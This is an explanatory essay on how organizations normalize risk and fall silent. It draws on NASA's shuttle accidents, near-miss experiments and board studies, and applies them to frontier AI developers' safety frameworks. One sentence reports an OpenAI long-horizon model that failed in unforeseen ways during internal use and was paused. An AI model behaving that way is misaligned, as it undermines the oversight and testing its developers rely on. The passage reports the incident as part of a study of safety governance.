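# How Organizations Stop Questioning Their Assumptions, and the Evidence from Frontier AI Developers

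## Four ways an organization stops questioning itself

Organizations sometimes press on with a plan that many of their capable members have good reason to doubt. Since the 1920s, psychologists and sociologists have studied how this happens in college fraternities, a space agency, boardrooms and hospitals. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) applied part of that work to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They worry that such a company could complete every safety process it has and still drift towards a disaster.

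Suppose twelve people at a review meeting have to approve a new product for release, and nobody can fully explain one of the test results. The chair mentions the result and asks whether anyone sees a reason to wait. Nobody speaks, and the release goes ahead. Anyone who reads the minutes will see a unanimous decision, but the silence could have had quite different causes, and a remedy that suits one of them may not help with another.

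### Doubting alone, doubting quietly, not doubting, not asking

Suppose that eight of the twelve were worried, but each of them saw eleven calm faces and concluded that no one else was. Psychologists call this **pluralistic ignorance**, which occurs when most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. Floyd Allport described the illusion in 1924, and he and his student Daniel Katz named it in 1931, according to Miller's *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023). Katz had surveyed White fraternity members. Most of them said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but they thought they were outnumbered and kept voting for exclusion.

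Most of the people who looked calm were worried. According to Miller, people in a meeting hide their alarm to avoid looking foolish, overestimate how much of it shows, and then assume that everyone else who looks calm is calm. In a large organization, people can also misjudge what others think simply because they hear mostly from their most vocal colleagues, who tend to hold the group's official values more strongly than the rest do.

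The natural remedy is to ask people privately what they think and show everyone the results. This can work, particularly in small decision-making groups, but Miller describes two limits. People who see the true figures usually adjust their estimates only part of the way towards them, and someone who learns that most colleagues agree with them may still fear the one who disagrees.

Now suppose that the eight knew about each other's worries because they had discussed them at lunch. They kept quiet in the meeting because the last person to hold up a release had missed a promotion, or because the last three objections had changed nothing. Morrison and Milliken (2000) named this **organizational silence** in a paper of the same title. It is the widespread withholding of known concerns because speaking seems risky or pointless. In a shorter article, *Sounds of Silence*, they reported that 85% of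 the working MBA students they had interviewed had at some time felt unable to raise a concern at work. MBA students don't represent all employees, but the figure is high enough to suggest that the experience is common. Morrison and Milliken add that managers may mistake the silence for agreement, and that staff may exaggerate the danger, since word of one missed promotion can spread as proof that the company punishes critics.

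These eight people need **psychological safety**, a shared belief that they can speak up, ask questions or admit mistakes without being punished or humiliated. Revealing their private opinions would tell them nothing new. Morrison and Milliken recommend anonymous channels and rewards for people who bring bad news. But people who think speaking up is useless also need to see an objection change a decision.

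In another version of the meeting, nobody was worried. The odd result had turned up before each of the last four releases. The first time, it caused alarm, but engineers looked into it, found a reason to accept it, and nothing bad followed. By this meeting, it was on a list of known issues. This is the **normalization of deviance**, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from a safety standard as normal because nothing bad has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in a 1996 book on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Vaughan (1997) explained in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* that the people involved first read the evidence as a sign of danger and then, after due consideration, reinterpreted it as acceptable. She found that they were following the rules of their workplace, although others had expected to find them breaking rules.

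Vaughan also described how division of labour and reporting lines keep information from those who need it, without anyone hiding it. She called this **structural secrecy**, and it makes the process harder to notice. For example, the engineer who remembers the first alarm may now work in another department.

Encouraging this team to speak up doesn't help, because its members have no concerns to raise. Worse, managers who run a speak-up campaign and hear no concerns may feel reassured. The team needs a check that its own habits have not weakened, such as a limit written down before the results came in, or a reviewer who has not watched the last four releases go well. It also helps to treat a **near miss**, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, partly by luck, as a warning rather than a success. Much depends on which side has the **burden of proof**, meaning whether people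 must show that it is safe to go on or that it is not. Barkett and colleagues argue that schedule pressure tends to shift this burden to the people urging caution. They would require separate evidence of safety for each new generation of AI systems, whatever happened with the last one.

Finally, the twelve may have checked that the result was within the limit but never asked where the limit came from or why the product had to go out on Thursday. Alvesson and Spicer (2012), in *A Stupidity-Based Theory of Organizations*, called this **functional stupidity**, which they define as an organizationally supported failure to question assumptions, ask for reasons or think beyond the immediate task. It differs from ignorance, because more information would not fix it, and from what economists call bounded rationality, where people decide as well as they can with limited time and knowledge. Alvesson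 and Spicer stress that intelligent people do it too. They call it functional because it often helps work run smoothly, lets people feel sure of what they are doing, and keeps them from getting a reputation for being difficult.

Unlike in normalized deviance, there was never an alarm here for anyone to explain away, so someone has to raise the question. One way is a **premortem**, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and lists the reasons. Another is to allow **authentic dissent**, which is disagreement from someone who holds the view rather than from a devil's advocate assigned to argue it. Either gives people a reason to examine premises they can ignore in their ordinary work.

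An organization could partly distinguish the four by privately asking everyone in the room whether they would delay the release and how many of the others they think would. If many people would delay but believe that few others would, the problem is pluralistic ignorance. If many would delay and guess the number correctly, the problem is more likely silence. If hardly anyone would delay, the answers are not enough to identify the cause, and someone has to search the files for an earlier time when the same result caused concern. Finding one suggests normalization, while finding none suggests either functional stupidity or a safe product. Real meetings will be less clear-cut, because the four can overlap or change over time. A newcomer may be afraid to mention something that longtime staff stopped noticing years ago, and a doubt that goes unvoiced for long enough can die out, so that silence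 becomes sincere agreement.

### Running the risk on purpose

The quiet meeting may also have an innocent explanation, or at least one in which nobody failed to think. The twelve may have argued about the test result all Wednesday, estimated the chance of trouble and decided to accept it, leaving them nothing to discuss on Thursday.

Barkett and colleagues contrast normalization with the "amoral calculator" model, in which decision-makers knowingly violate a safety norm because they have calculated that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The two look much the same from outside. Vaughan expected to find misconduct when she began studying the Challenger case but changed her mind in the archives, as she recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

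"Amoral" is too harsh a word for many deliberate choices. A company may think hard about a danger, dislike it, and still proceed because its competitors will. One such situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by proceeding whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone held back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI developers and reported that OpenAI researchers had signed a petition for slower progress. Anthropic wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for more coordination on pacing.

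People who sign such letters are still questioning assumptions, and doing so openly. If competition is driving their employers, a premortem will not help much. The companies need an agreement that rivals can check, or a law. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

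The two kinds of explanation can mix, however. "If we stop, the others won't" is a claim about the world, and it may be true. But if nobody at a company checks it any more, it has become one of the assumptions Alvesson and Spicer wrote about. If the choice was deliberate, somebody should be able to say who weighed the risk, what they thought the odds were, and what would have changed their minds.

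### What frontier developers decide, and who decides it

At a frontier developer, a **risk decision** is a choice to train, test, use internally, release, pause or restart an AI model in view of the harm it could do. Release gets most of the public attention, but it comes late. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the company's precautions into those for research (where models run in sealed-off computing environments), internal deployment and external deployment. Internal use can go wrong even without a release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that failed in new ways during limited use inside the company. Existing tests had missed these failures, and OpenAI paused access to the model.

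To guide these choices, developers publish **safety frameworks**, rules linking what a model can do to the safeguards it requires. OpenAI set out two thresholds in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development as well. OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

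Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. So executives who also have a business to run normally make the final decision. But according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, the board committee can halt a release, and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay.

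OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European legal requirements. The severe harms it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Before releasing a model within the framework's scope, OpenAI judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and records why, including foreseeable conditions under which the reasons might no longer hold. Recording those conditions could protect against normalization, because a later team could see what ought to alarm them. But whether a model has crossed a threshold is still a "holistic judgment", and a group making a judgment can fall silent in any of the ways described above.

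The same documents put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, at least on paper. OpenAI says that when it could not rule out that a model had reached a new threshold, it treated the model as having done so. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. OpenAI says it is still building towards full safety cases, of the sort used in aviation and nuclear power.

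### Kinds of evidence

Most of what researchers know about normalized deviance comes from **case reconstruction**, in which they use memos, transcripts and interviews to work out what people knew at each point. It is the only method that follows a decision across several years, but its main weakness is hindsight. Vaughan found that signals that looked unmistakable after the Challenger accident had seemed mixed, weak or routine to the people who received them.

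The choice of cases is a separate problem, and a worse one for anyone who wants a list of warning signs. Researchers usually study organizations because something terrible happened there. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 projects ended in disaster, and that all 10 had tight schedules and managers who overruled engineers. An investigator who reads only those 10 files will find this warning sign every time. But if 600 of the 990 successful projects had it too, then only 10 of the 610 projects with the sign ended in disaster, about 1.6%, compared with 1% of all projects. The sign does indicate a higher risk, but the difference is so small that it is nearly useless as a warning. Barkett and colleagues say their own cases establish how the dynamics operate, "not how often they end in failure".

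A **survey** can reach organizations where nothing has gone wrong. It is also the most direct way to detect pluralistic ignorance, a gap between what people think and what they believe others think. But a one-time survey cannot establish that silence caused a bad decision, and employees who are afraid to speak may also be afraid to answer.

In a **controlled experiment**, researchers randomly assign people or groups to different conditions, such as with and without a dissenter, so that they can attribute a difference in results to the condition if it is larger than chance would produce. The setting is less realistic than an organization, because volunteers who will never meet again have no careers to protect and no product to ship. Even this kind of evidence is thin for pluralistic ignorance. Miller writes that researchers have seldom tried to produce it in the laboratory or to predict where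 it will occur, and mostly invoke it to explain results they already have.

A **field trial** tests a remedy in a working organization or community, ideally alongside a comparison group without it. Miller describes one by Christine Schroeder and Deborah Prentice, who brought college students together to discuss campus drinking norms and what they privately thought of them. Excessive drinking fell, particularly among students most open to social influence. It is harder to test remedies for catastrophes this way, because catastrophes are too rare to count. Researchers have to measure something more frequent, such as how many problems staff report, and hope that it tracks the danger.

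A **pooled analysis** combines the results of many studies to estimate an average effect. This evens out the quirks of individual studies but keeps any faults they share. The same is true of reviews that collect findings without averaging them. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail that found signs of normalized deviance in every industry. This is good evidence that the pattern is widespread, but it doesn't show how likely an organization with the pattern is to have an accident, especially if the original researchers chose to study places where they already suspected trouble.

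Barkett and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty with AI developers, which is that the full record of a normalized danger exists only after the failure. The public evidence so far, such as departing safety researchers and rewritten safety policies, is consistent with both drift and companies learning as they go.

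## NASA's O-rings and foam: how a known danger became routine

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of its booster rockets. NASA had known for years that hot gas was damaging these seals. It had also known about falling foam before 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home because a piece of insulating foam had punctured its wing during launch.

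### From first damage to acceptable risk

Each booster joint had a primary O-ring and a secondary O-ring as backup. The design allowed for no erosion, so the joint was already out of specification when engineers first found that hot gas had eroded a seal. They studied the damage, decided the joint could tolerate it, and kept flying. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which compares the two accidents, treats this first acceptance as the turning point. After that, engineers took further erosion as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

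In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996, new edition 2015), Vaughan describes a cycle of five steps. A sign of danger appeared, officials formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each time the cycle repeated, the engineers compared the new damage with what they had accepted in the previous round. To take invented numbers, a team that has accepted 1 mm of erosion may find 1.3 mm close enough, and later 1.6 mm, without ever having to defend 1.6 mm against the original limit of zero. Vaughan said in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that "they continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

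The damage was becoming more common. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers had found erosion after 14 of the 24 earlier missions, including nine of the last ten. Even so, NASA lowered its official rating of the danger. It had classed the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning that its failure would probably destroy the shuttle or kill the crew. According to the accident board, NASA later moved the joint to a lower class for parts with a backup, and closed the problem in its reporting system in the month before the launch. Sedlar and colleagues quote a booster manager who said afterwards that erosion was "no longer considered an anomaly" that engineers had to fix before launching again, because NASA expected it.

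The clearest warning came in January 1985, a year before the accident, when a shuttle launched after three unusually cold nights on the pad and hot gas got past the primary O-ring and reached the secondary. Engineers realized they needed to test how cold affected the seals. But the erosion was within the range they had seen before, the secondary ring was undamaged, and such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida. They gave the tests a low priority and still didn't have the data a year later.

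### The night before the launch

The forecast temperature for Challenger's launch was about −1 °C. Morton Thiokol, the contractor responsible for the booster motors, had too little test data to know whether the seals would work below 12 °C, and its engineers recommended a delay. From 8:45 to 11:15 on the evening before the launch, 34 people at Thiokol and two NASA centres discussed the recommendation by telephone.

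Nobody had reopened a risk assessment on the eve of a launch before. The engineers and managers had no procedure for it, so they followed the habits of the Flight Readiness Review, NASA's formal process for clearing a shuttle to fly, where people expected numbers to support any argument. The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly could say only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, repeated Thiokol's own earlier reasons for flying. He also asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

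Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately. When they could not agree, the managers voted without the engineers, then came back on the line and recommended launching. A NASA official asked if anyone had anything to add, and nobody spoke.

Engineers normally had to show that it was safe to fly, but that night, according to the board, managers expected them to show that it was unsafe. This reversal of the burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence, because the side with the burden loses if nobody knows the answer. The lack of cold-weather data, normally a reason to wait, therefore became a reason to launch. NASA lacked the data because it had already decided that the problem was minor.

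The engineers who still objected at the end of the call stayed silent. They later testified that they had felt intimidated by management's authority, were used to letting managers decide, and lacked the numbers to argue further. This was organizational silence, because they had not come to see the danger as normal. Some others with useful information had kept quiet earlier because they had not worked on the O-rings recently or assumed that someone closer to the problem had better data. Encouragement might have helped all these people speak up, but it could not have supplied the missing tests.

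### Did NASA's managers gamble?

Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* summarizes Vaughan's finding that nobody had gambled with lives they understood to be at risk. NASA's managers thought they had a maintenance problem. As one of them said, "we were just eroding rubber O-rings". Vaughan therefore disagrees with the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated Challenger, who compared launching shuttles with known problems to Russian roulette, where the player knows that the next shot may kill.

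In Vaughan's explanation, capable people went on believing this partly because of **production pressure**, the demand for results on time and within budget. NASA had promised the White House and Congress a tight launch schedule and treated the shuttle as a working transport vehicle, although it was still experimental. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan said that outside pressures "trickle down through the organisation in very subtle and insidious ways".

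NASA gave money and time first to problems it had classed as serious, and a problem classed as minor could not delay a launch. Problems classed as minor therefore did not get the tests that might have shown they were serious, and engineers could ignore a danger without being ordered to. Barkett and colleagues see similar pressure in the competition between AI developers.

Structural secrecy, the way an organization's structure hides information from the people in it, also contributed. Senior managers relied on engineers several levels below them for the analysis. As a risk assessment moved up through the Flight Readiness Review, each level had to shorten it and reach a consensus, which removed doubts and qualifications. A senior manager could therefore read every document he received and still not learn how uncertain the engineers were. Everyone responsible signed the final assessment, and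 the board thought this left no one accountable.

Vaughan's account is more convincing for the years of O-ring damage than for the evening before the launch. By then engineers had told managers plainly that they were worried, and Thiokol's managers described their reversal as a decision to accept risk. But years of safe flights had led them to underestimate that risk, which is different from knowingly endangering seven lives to keep to the schedule.

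### The same pattern with foam

The original design also did not allow for foam breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank and hitting the vehicle. But even before the first flight, NASA had expected some damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles and budgeted for repairs. When engineers found that foam was damaging the tiles, they treated it as more of the same repair work. NASA called such events "in-family", meaning they fell within its past experience.

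In October 2002, a large piece of foam from the tank damaged part of a booster. NASA had given earlier foam losses from the same part of the tank "In-Flight Anomaly" status, but this time managers gave the event a lower status. They set the deadline for corrective action after the next launch, then postponed it until after the following one, which was Columbia's last flight.

Foam hit Columbia about 82 seconds after lift-off. Engineers at several NASA centres began studying the strike without waiting for instructions, and some asked the Defense Department for pictures of the wing. Managers cancelled the request, which had not gone through the proper channels, and apologized to the Defense Department for it. They asked the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for pictures without telling them how, so the engineers had to prove that the strike was dangerous before they could get the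 pictures that could have shown whether it was.

Information was also lost on its way to senior managers. The engineers reported that their damage analysis was incomplete and uncertain. The manager who passed it on thought it was rigorous, and gave only an informal spoken summary that left out the uncertainties. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, kept repeating that foam was a maintenance matter. She was also due to manage launch integration for the next mission, so a delay would have affected her own work.

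Engineers had left a trail of increasingly worried documents about the O-rings, but the board found no such trail about foam. Foam seems to have been more fully normalized, since hardly anyone objected to it before Columbia's last flight.

The problem recurred even though NASA had reorganized after Challenger. According to the board, later budget cuts and management decisions undid many of the changes. The agency had reduced its safety staff, and one person held at least three safety posts. It had no systematic way to track trends, and when investigators asked for the figures, it took surprisingly long to assemble them.

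This isn't an independent test of Vaughan's theory, though. The board used the concept of normalization of deviance in its own analysis, even in a section heading, and investigators who know what pattern to look for are more likely to find it.

### Testing whether luck reassures people

Historical cases cannot isolate the effect of a near miss, because real organizations also have deadlines, budgets and office politics. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested the effect in experiments. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure.

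The participants rated the lucky manager much the same as the successful one, and rated managers whose projects failed significantly differently from both. The NASA participants showed this tendency despite their experience in spaceflight. In an organization that promotes people on results, a manager who took a bad risk and got away with it would therefore have little reason to change.

In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley had participants run a simulated mission and make daily operating decisions using estimates of wheel damage. Students' pay depended on their results. In their second experiment, both groups saw the same failure data, but only one also read a paragraph about an earlier near miss. People with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often.

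Dillon and Tinsley concluded that Bayesian updating did not fully account for the results. Under that explanation, participants were rationally treating each safe outcome as some evidence that the activity was safe. But participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

The shuttle's safe flights with O-ring erosion justified little reassurance. Suppose each such flight had a 1 in 15 chance of ending in disaster. The probability of 14 in a row returning safely would be (14/15)¹⁴, or about 38%. NASA's 14 safe returns were therefore consistent with a risk that nobody would knowingly have accepted. The erosion was also direct evidence that the seals were not working as designed, which should have raised estimates of the risk.

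How people see a near miss also affects how much risk they take afterward. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimated later danger and took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. *Interpreting Near Misses*, from AIHA, an association of workplace-health professionals, calls these "resilient" near misses and contrasts them with "vulnerable" ones, where people notice how close the disaster came. Vulnerable near misses seem to leave people about as cautious as those who have heard of no near miss.

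### What helped people notice near misses

Follow-up work suggests that organizations can weaken the effect. *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) reports three studies with MBA students and with NASA managers and contractors. Participants examined near misses more critically after messages that stressed accountability, the project's importance or the need to avoid risk.

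*Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* found similar evidence in anomaly reports from unmanned NASA missions. People reported more near misses when the organization had a stronger **safety climate** (it visibly treated safety as a priority) and when more was at stake in the project. Each factor had its own effect, and the two also interacted. Laboratory experiments then confirmed that each made people more likely to distinguish a near miss from a success.

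These studies measure recognition and reporting, and more reports don't necessarily lead to fewer accidents. A message that people read minutes before a task may also have less effect when they hear it every week from a manager who is cutting the safety budget. NASA's leaders stressed safety before the Columbia accident, but employees concluded from the staff cuts that efficiency came first.

Reports can also miss dangers, because people report what they recognize as a problem. Peter Madsen, who studied airline near misses with Dillon and Tinsley, told Newswise that near misses people considered benign might be "slipping through the cracks". He advised airlines to look for events that the industry once considered unacceptable but that people now accept because they happen so often. This advice is more useful than a general request for vigilance, since airlines can follow it using old records.

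### NASA's changes after Columbia

NASA now has three technical authorities, for engineering, safety, and health and medical matters. Each has a chain of command separate from and equal to the one that runs the programmes, so a safety engineer can take a problem to someone who is not responsible for the launch date. People who disagree with a decision can also use a formal dissent procedure to record their objection and take it to a higher level.

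Both changes address things that went wrong in 1986 and 2003. With a separate chain of command, an objection doesn't have to pass through layers of managers who want to fly and who each shorten it. A written dissent would have been harder to overlook than the objections that went unspoken at the end of the Challenger call. But a dissent procedure only helps if someone objects, and before Columbia's last flight few people thought foam was worth objecting to. The independent authority is more relevant to that problem, provided its staff check old decisions to accept a risk as well as new complaints.

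NASA also hired the consulting firm BST to diagnose its safety culture and plan how to change it across the agency. BST's task included removing barriers to a safety mindset and introducing new norms.

It is hard to show that the reforms made flying safer. After the Columbia accident, the shuttle flew 22 more missions before it retired in 2011, and all of them returned safely. But NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about two in three. The clean record is therefore weak evidence that the reforms worked. The best evidence for this sort of change is still the indirect finding that a strong safety climate goes with more reporting.

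### How many tolerated problems did no harm?

NASA staff had to pick out the fatal anomaly from many that never hurt anyone, so a fair test of the warning signs has to include the harmless anomalies too.

The record gives only a partial count of the flights that had a known problem and returned safely. Fourteen flights with O-ring erosion returned before Challenger. Foam may have come off on every mission, and foam from the area involved in Columbia's loss came off on about 10% of the flights with usable images. Engineers expected many anomalies on each mission, and 111 of the first 113 flights returned safely. NASA was therefore flying with a problem it had decided to tolerate on nearly every mission, so knowing this would have been almost no help in predicting which two would fail.

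Much of the other research doesn't compare near misses that preceded disasters with those that didn't. In an article quoted in Avoision's *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2019), near-miss researchers reported that several near misses preceded every disaster and business crisis they studied. Because they started with disasters, their finding doesn't show how often near misses occur without a disaster following.

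A similar weakness affects the review by Sedlar and colleagues, which Barkett and colleagues cite as evidence that the pattern exists across industries. Sedlar and colleagues searched databases for papers that used terms such as "normalization of deviance" or "risk normalization", and kept 33, so finding the idea in every industry they covered was to be expected. Thirteen of the papers are conceptual, and most of the rest are case studies, reviews, analyses of incident reports or interview studies. Twenty-one of the 33 relied on secondary data, and only one evaluated an intervention, using observation and two focus groups on hospital wards.

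Sedlar and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe their own model, which links production pressure, leadership, culture and the absence of bad consequences, as preliminary and untested. The review is still useful as a list of places to look for problems.

In the years before Columbia, NASA stopped launches over wiring faults and over cracked parts in the ball strut tie rod assembly, sometimes for months. It was under schedule pressure then too, so pressure alone cannot explain why it kept flying with loose foam. According to the board, the wiring faults and cracked parts could obviously lead to the loss of a mission, while after years of safe flights, people had come to think of foam as a nuisance.

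This makes schedule pressure a weak sign by itself. The more useful signs concern what happened to one particular problem over time, and someone outside the team could look for them before anything goes wrong:

- The acceptable limit has moved after a result exceeded it. Comparing today's limit with the first one ever written down will reveal more than comparing it with last year's.
- Managers have lowered the official seriousness of a problem without a new test or a redesign to justify it.
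- Engineers can describe what keeps happening but not why. That was true of both the O-rings and the foam.
- The team has put off a test because the problem is minor, when only the test could establish that it is minor.
- People who want to wait have to prove that there is a danger, and missing data counts in favour of going ahead.
- Reports of a problem are falling although nobody has fixed it. Sedlar and colleagues cite research by Dillon and others showing that reported anomalies declined before both shuttle accidents. The researchers thought people had probably stopped seeing the anomalies as worth reporting. Fewer reports can also mean that repairs worked, so an outsider has to check the repair records before drawing either conclusion.

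## Company directors who doubted in private

NASA's engineers left documents that investigators could read years later, but unspoken doubts leave no record, so researchers have to ask people what they think. James Westphal and Michael Bednar, then at the University of Texas at Austin, asked company directors and published the results in *Administrative Science Quarterly* in 2005.

### Silence on struggling boards

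Westphal and Bednar surveyed outside directors of more than 200 midsized public corporations. Outside directors sit on a company's board but don't work for the company, and their job is to judge its strategy independently. The survey covered the directors' own concerns about strategy and their impressions of what other directors thought.

At companies that were doing badly, directors privately doubted the strategy but assumed their fellow directors were confident in it, according to Simply Psychology's *Pluralistic Ignorance*. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reported that outside directors tended to keep their doubts to themselves when no one else on the board was expressing any. "Each individual doesn't want to be the first to speak up," Westphal told the Review in an interview. The other directors then held back too, and the company persisted with the poor strategy.

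Pluralistic ignorance can arise even among people sitting at one table, although the sociologist Robert Merton thought it belonged to large groups whose members seldom observe one another. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* describes an experiment in which confused participants avoided asking for help because they feared embarrassment, but assumed that the others hadn't asked because they understood the task.

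The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a small Denver charity in the 1990s where one outspoken board member wanted the charity to run a needle exchange illegally. The vice president, Mary Seawell, disagreed but sat through months of meetings about the plan because she thought no one else did. When she finally objected, several others quickly agreed with her. The conflict that followed began the charity's eventual collapse, so speaking up had serious consequences, and waiting for months may have made them worse.

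Westphal and Bednar found that the misperception was most likely on boards whose members had few friendships with each other and differed in gender, education or work background. This surprised the social psychologist Benoît Monin, because people usually blame a board's silence on too much cohesion. Monin, Westphal and Bednar concluded that social ties can make people more or less likely to express doubt, and that nobody yet knew when each would happen.

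Friends on a board probably talk between meetings and learn what the others really think. That isn't a good reason to fill a board with similar people, who may understand each other well but have fewer doubts to share. A chair could instead give directors who barely know each other more time to talk without managers in the room. Westphal's own suggestions were to teach boards about pluralistic ignorance, appoint devil's advocates, or have directors write down a strategy's pros and cons anonymously for a leader to read out. The written exercise deals most directly with the misperception, because the board hears the doubts without anyone having to go first.

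The study is better evidence that this happens on boards than of how much damage it does. Neither Simply Psychology nor the Stanford Social Innovation Review reports how many directors replied, how large the gap was, or how much longer companies persisted because of it. Directors of a failing company also have a reason to exaggerate their doubts, since few people want to admit they believed in the plan, and exaggeration would make the gap look larger than it was.

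Westphal later studied a similar problem among stock analysts. Zhu and Westphal (2011), in *Misperceiving the Beliefs of Others*, argued that analysts reacted favourably when companies announced plans to buy back their own shares, despite private reservations, because they underestimated how many other analysts had the same reservations. They expected analysts who often talked to one another to make this mistake less. That fits the finding about friendships on boards, but it isn't an independent replication, because Westphal worked on both studies.

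### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually measure pluralistic ignorance by asking people whether they hold a view and what share of their colleagues they think hold it. The gap is the average estimate minus the actual share, so it is negative if people underestimate how common the view is.

At the bank Santander UK, for example, men thought on average that 65% of their colleagues would encourage another man to work flexibly. The actual figure was 99%, or 34 percentage points higher, according to slides published by King's College London.

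Individual guesses can vary a lot within such a gap. Suppose 60% of a large group doubt a plan. On average, the doubters guess that 40% of the group doubt it, while everyone else guesses 20%. The average guess is (0.6 × 40) + (0.4 × 20) = 32%, which gives a gap of −28 points. The doubters guess higher than the others, a pattern psychologists call false consensus, but their guess is still too low.

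Careless guessing may explain part of a gap between the average guess and the true figure. When the true figure is 99%, a guess can be 99 points too low but only one point too high, so the errors can't cancel out. A large gap means more when the true figure is closer to 50%.

People may also lie about their own views. For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) asked roughly 1,500 married Saudi men aged 18 to 35 whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and 82% said yes. To check whether the men were answering truthfully, the researchers also ran a **list experiment**, in which people say how many policies on a list they support but not which ones. Some men saw a list that included women working outside the home, and others saw the list without it. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives an estimate of support without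 exposing anyone's answer. A difference of 0.8 means 80% support, which was the researchers' estimate, so there was little sign that men had lied when asked directly.

A low response rate can cause a different error. In Santander's second survey, 50.6% of the men replied. If the first survey's response rate was no higher, and only 30% of the men who ignored it supported flexible working, then true support was about 65%, which is what the men had guessed. Such a big difference between men who replied and men who didn't is unlikely, but a much smaller one could account for a gap of five or ten points.

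Missing answers matter even more on a board. If seven of ten directors reply and four of them are worried, the true number could be from four to seven, so an average guess that 50% are worried might be too low, too high or correct. Directors may also fear that colleagues will recognize their answers, and a list experiment wouldn't help with only ten people because the averages would be too unreliable. Counting signatures on an open letter, such as those AI researchers have signed, can't replace a private survey because it includes only people willing to sign publicly.

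Even an accurately measured gap doesn't prove that it kept people quiet, since they may also have feared the boss. Experiments can come closer to identifying a cause. In 1968, Bibb Latané and John Darley had participants fill in questionnaires while what looked like smoke came through a wall vent. Simply Psychology reports that 75% of people who were alone raised the alarm, compared with 38% in groups of three. In interviews afterwards, people from the groups said they had hesitated to look anxious and had watched the others for signs of alarm.

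### Correcting the mistake

If people keep quiet because they misjudge their colleagues' views, telling them the real views should change what they do. Much of the early research on this concerned student drinking. In 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that most of the Princeton students they surveyed were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they believed the average student was. Over the following months, the men's attitudes moved towards the norm they had imagined, but the women's did not. Directors could therefore lose their doubts before a survey could reveal them.

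Colleges tried to correct the misperception in two main ways. They publicized how much students really drank, as Perkins and Berkowitz had proposed in 1986, and campuses later used the same approach for smoking, gambling and academic dishonesty. They also had students discuss the misperception together, and drinking fell in Schroeder and Prentice's trial of this method. That trial is not good evidence for publicity campaigns, because students in a discussion can hear their classmates' doubts for themselves.

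Bursztyn and colleagues tested a correction more directly in their Saudi study. They recruited 500 young married men in Riyadh and grouped them into sessions of 30, each drawn from one part of the city. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then rewarded the men for accurately guessing how many others in their session had agreed. About three-quarters guessed too low, even though the average man knew 15 of the other 29.

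The researchers told a random half of the men the true number for their session. Every man then chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. About 32% of the men who had heard the number chose the app, compared with 23% of those who had not. The increase came from men who had guessed too low, whose sign-up rate rose from 21% to about 33%. The information made no difference to the rest, which suggests that it worked by correcting a mistake and not simply by promoting the app.

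Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men. About 16% of those who had heard the true number said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. About 6% of the first group and 1% of the second said their wives had been to an interview. The study was too small to establish whether more of the wives had found work.

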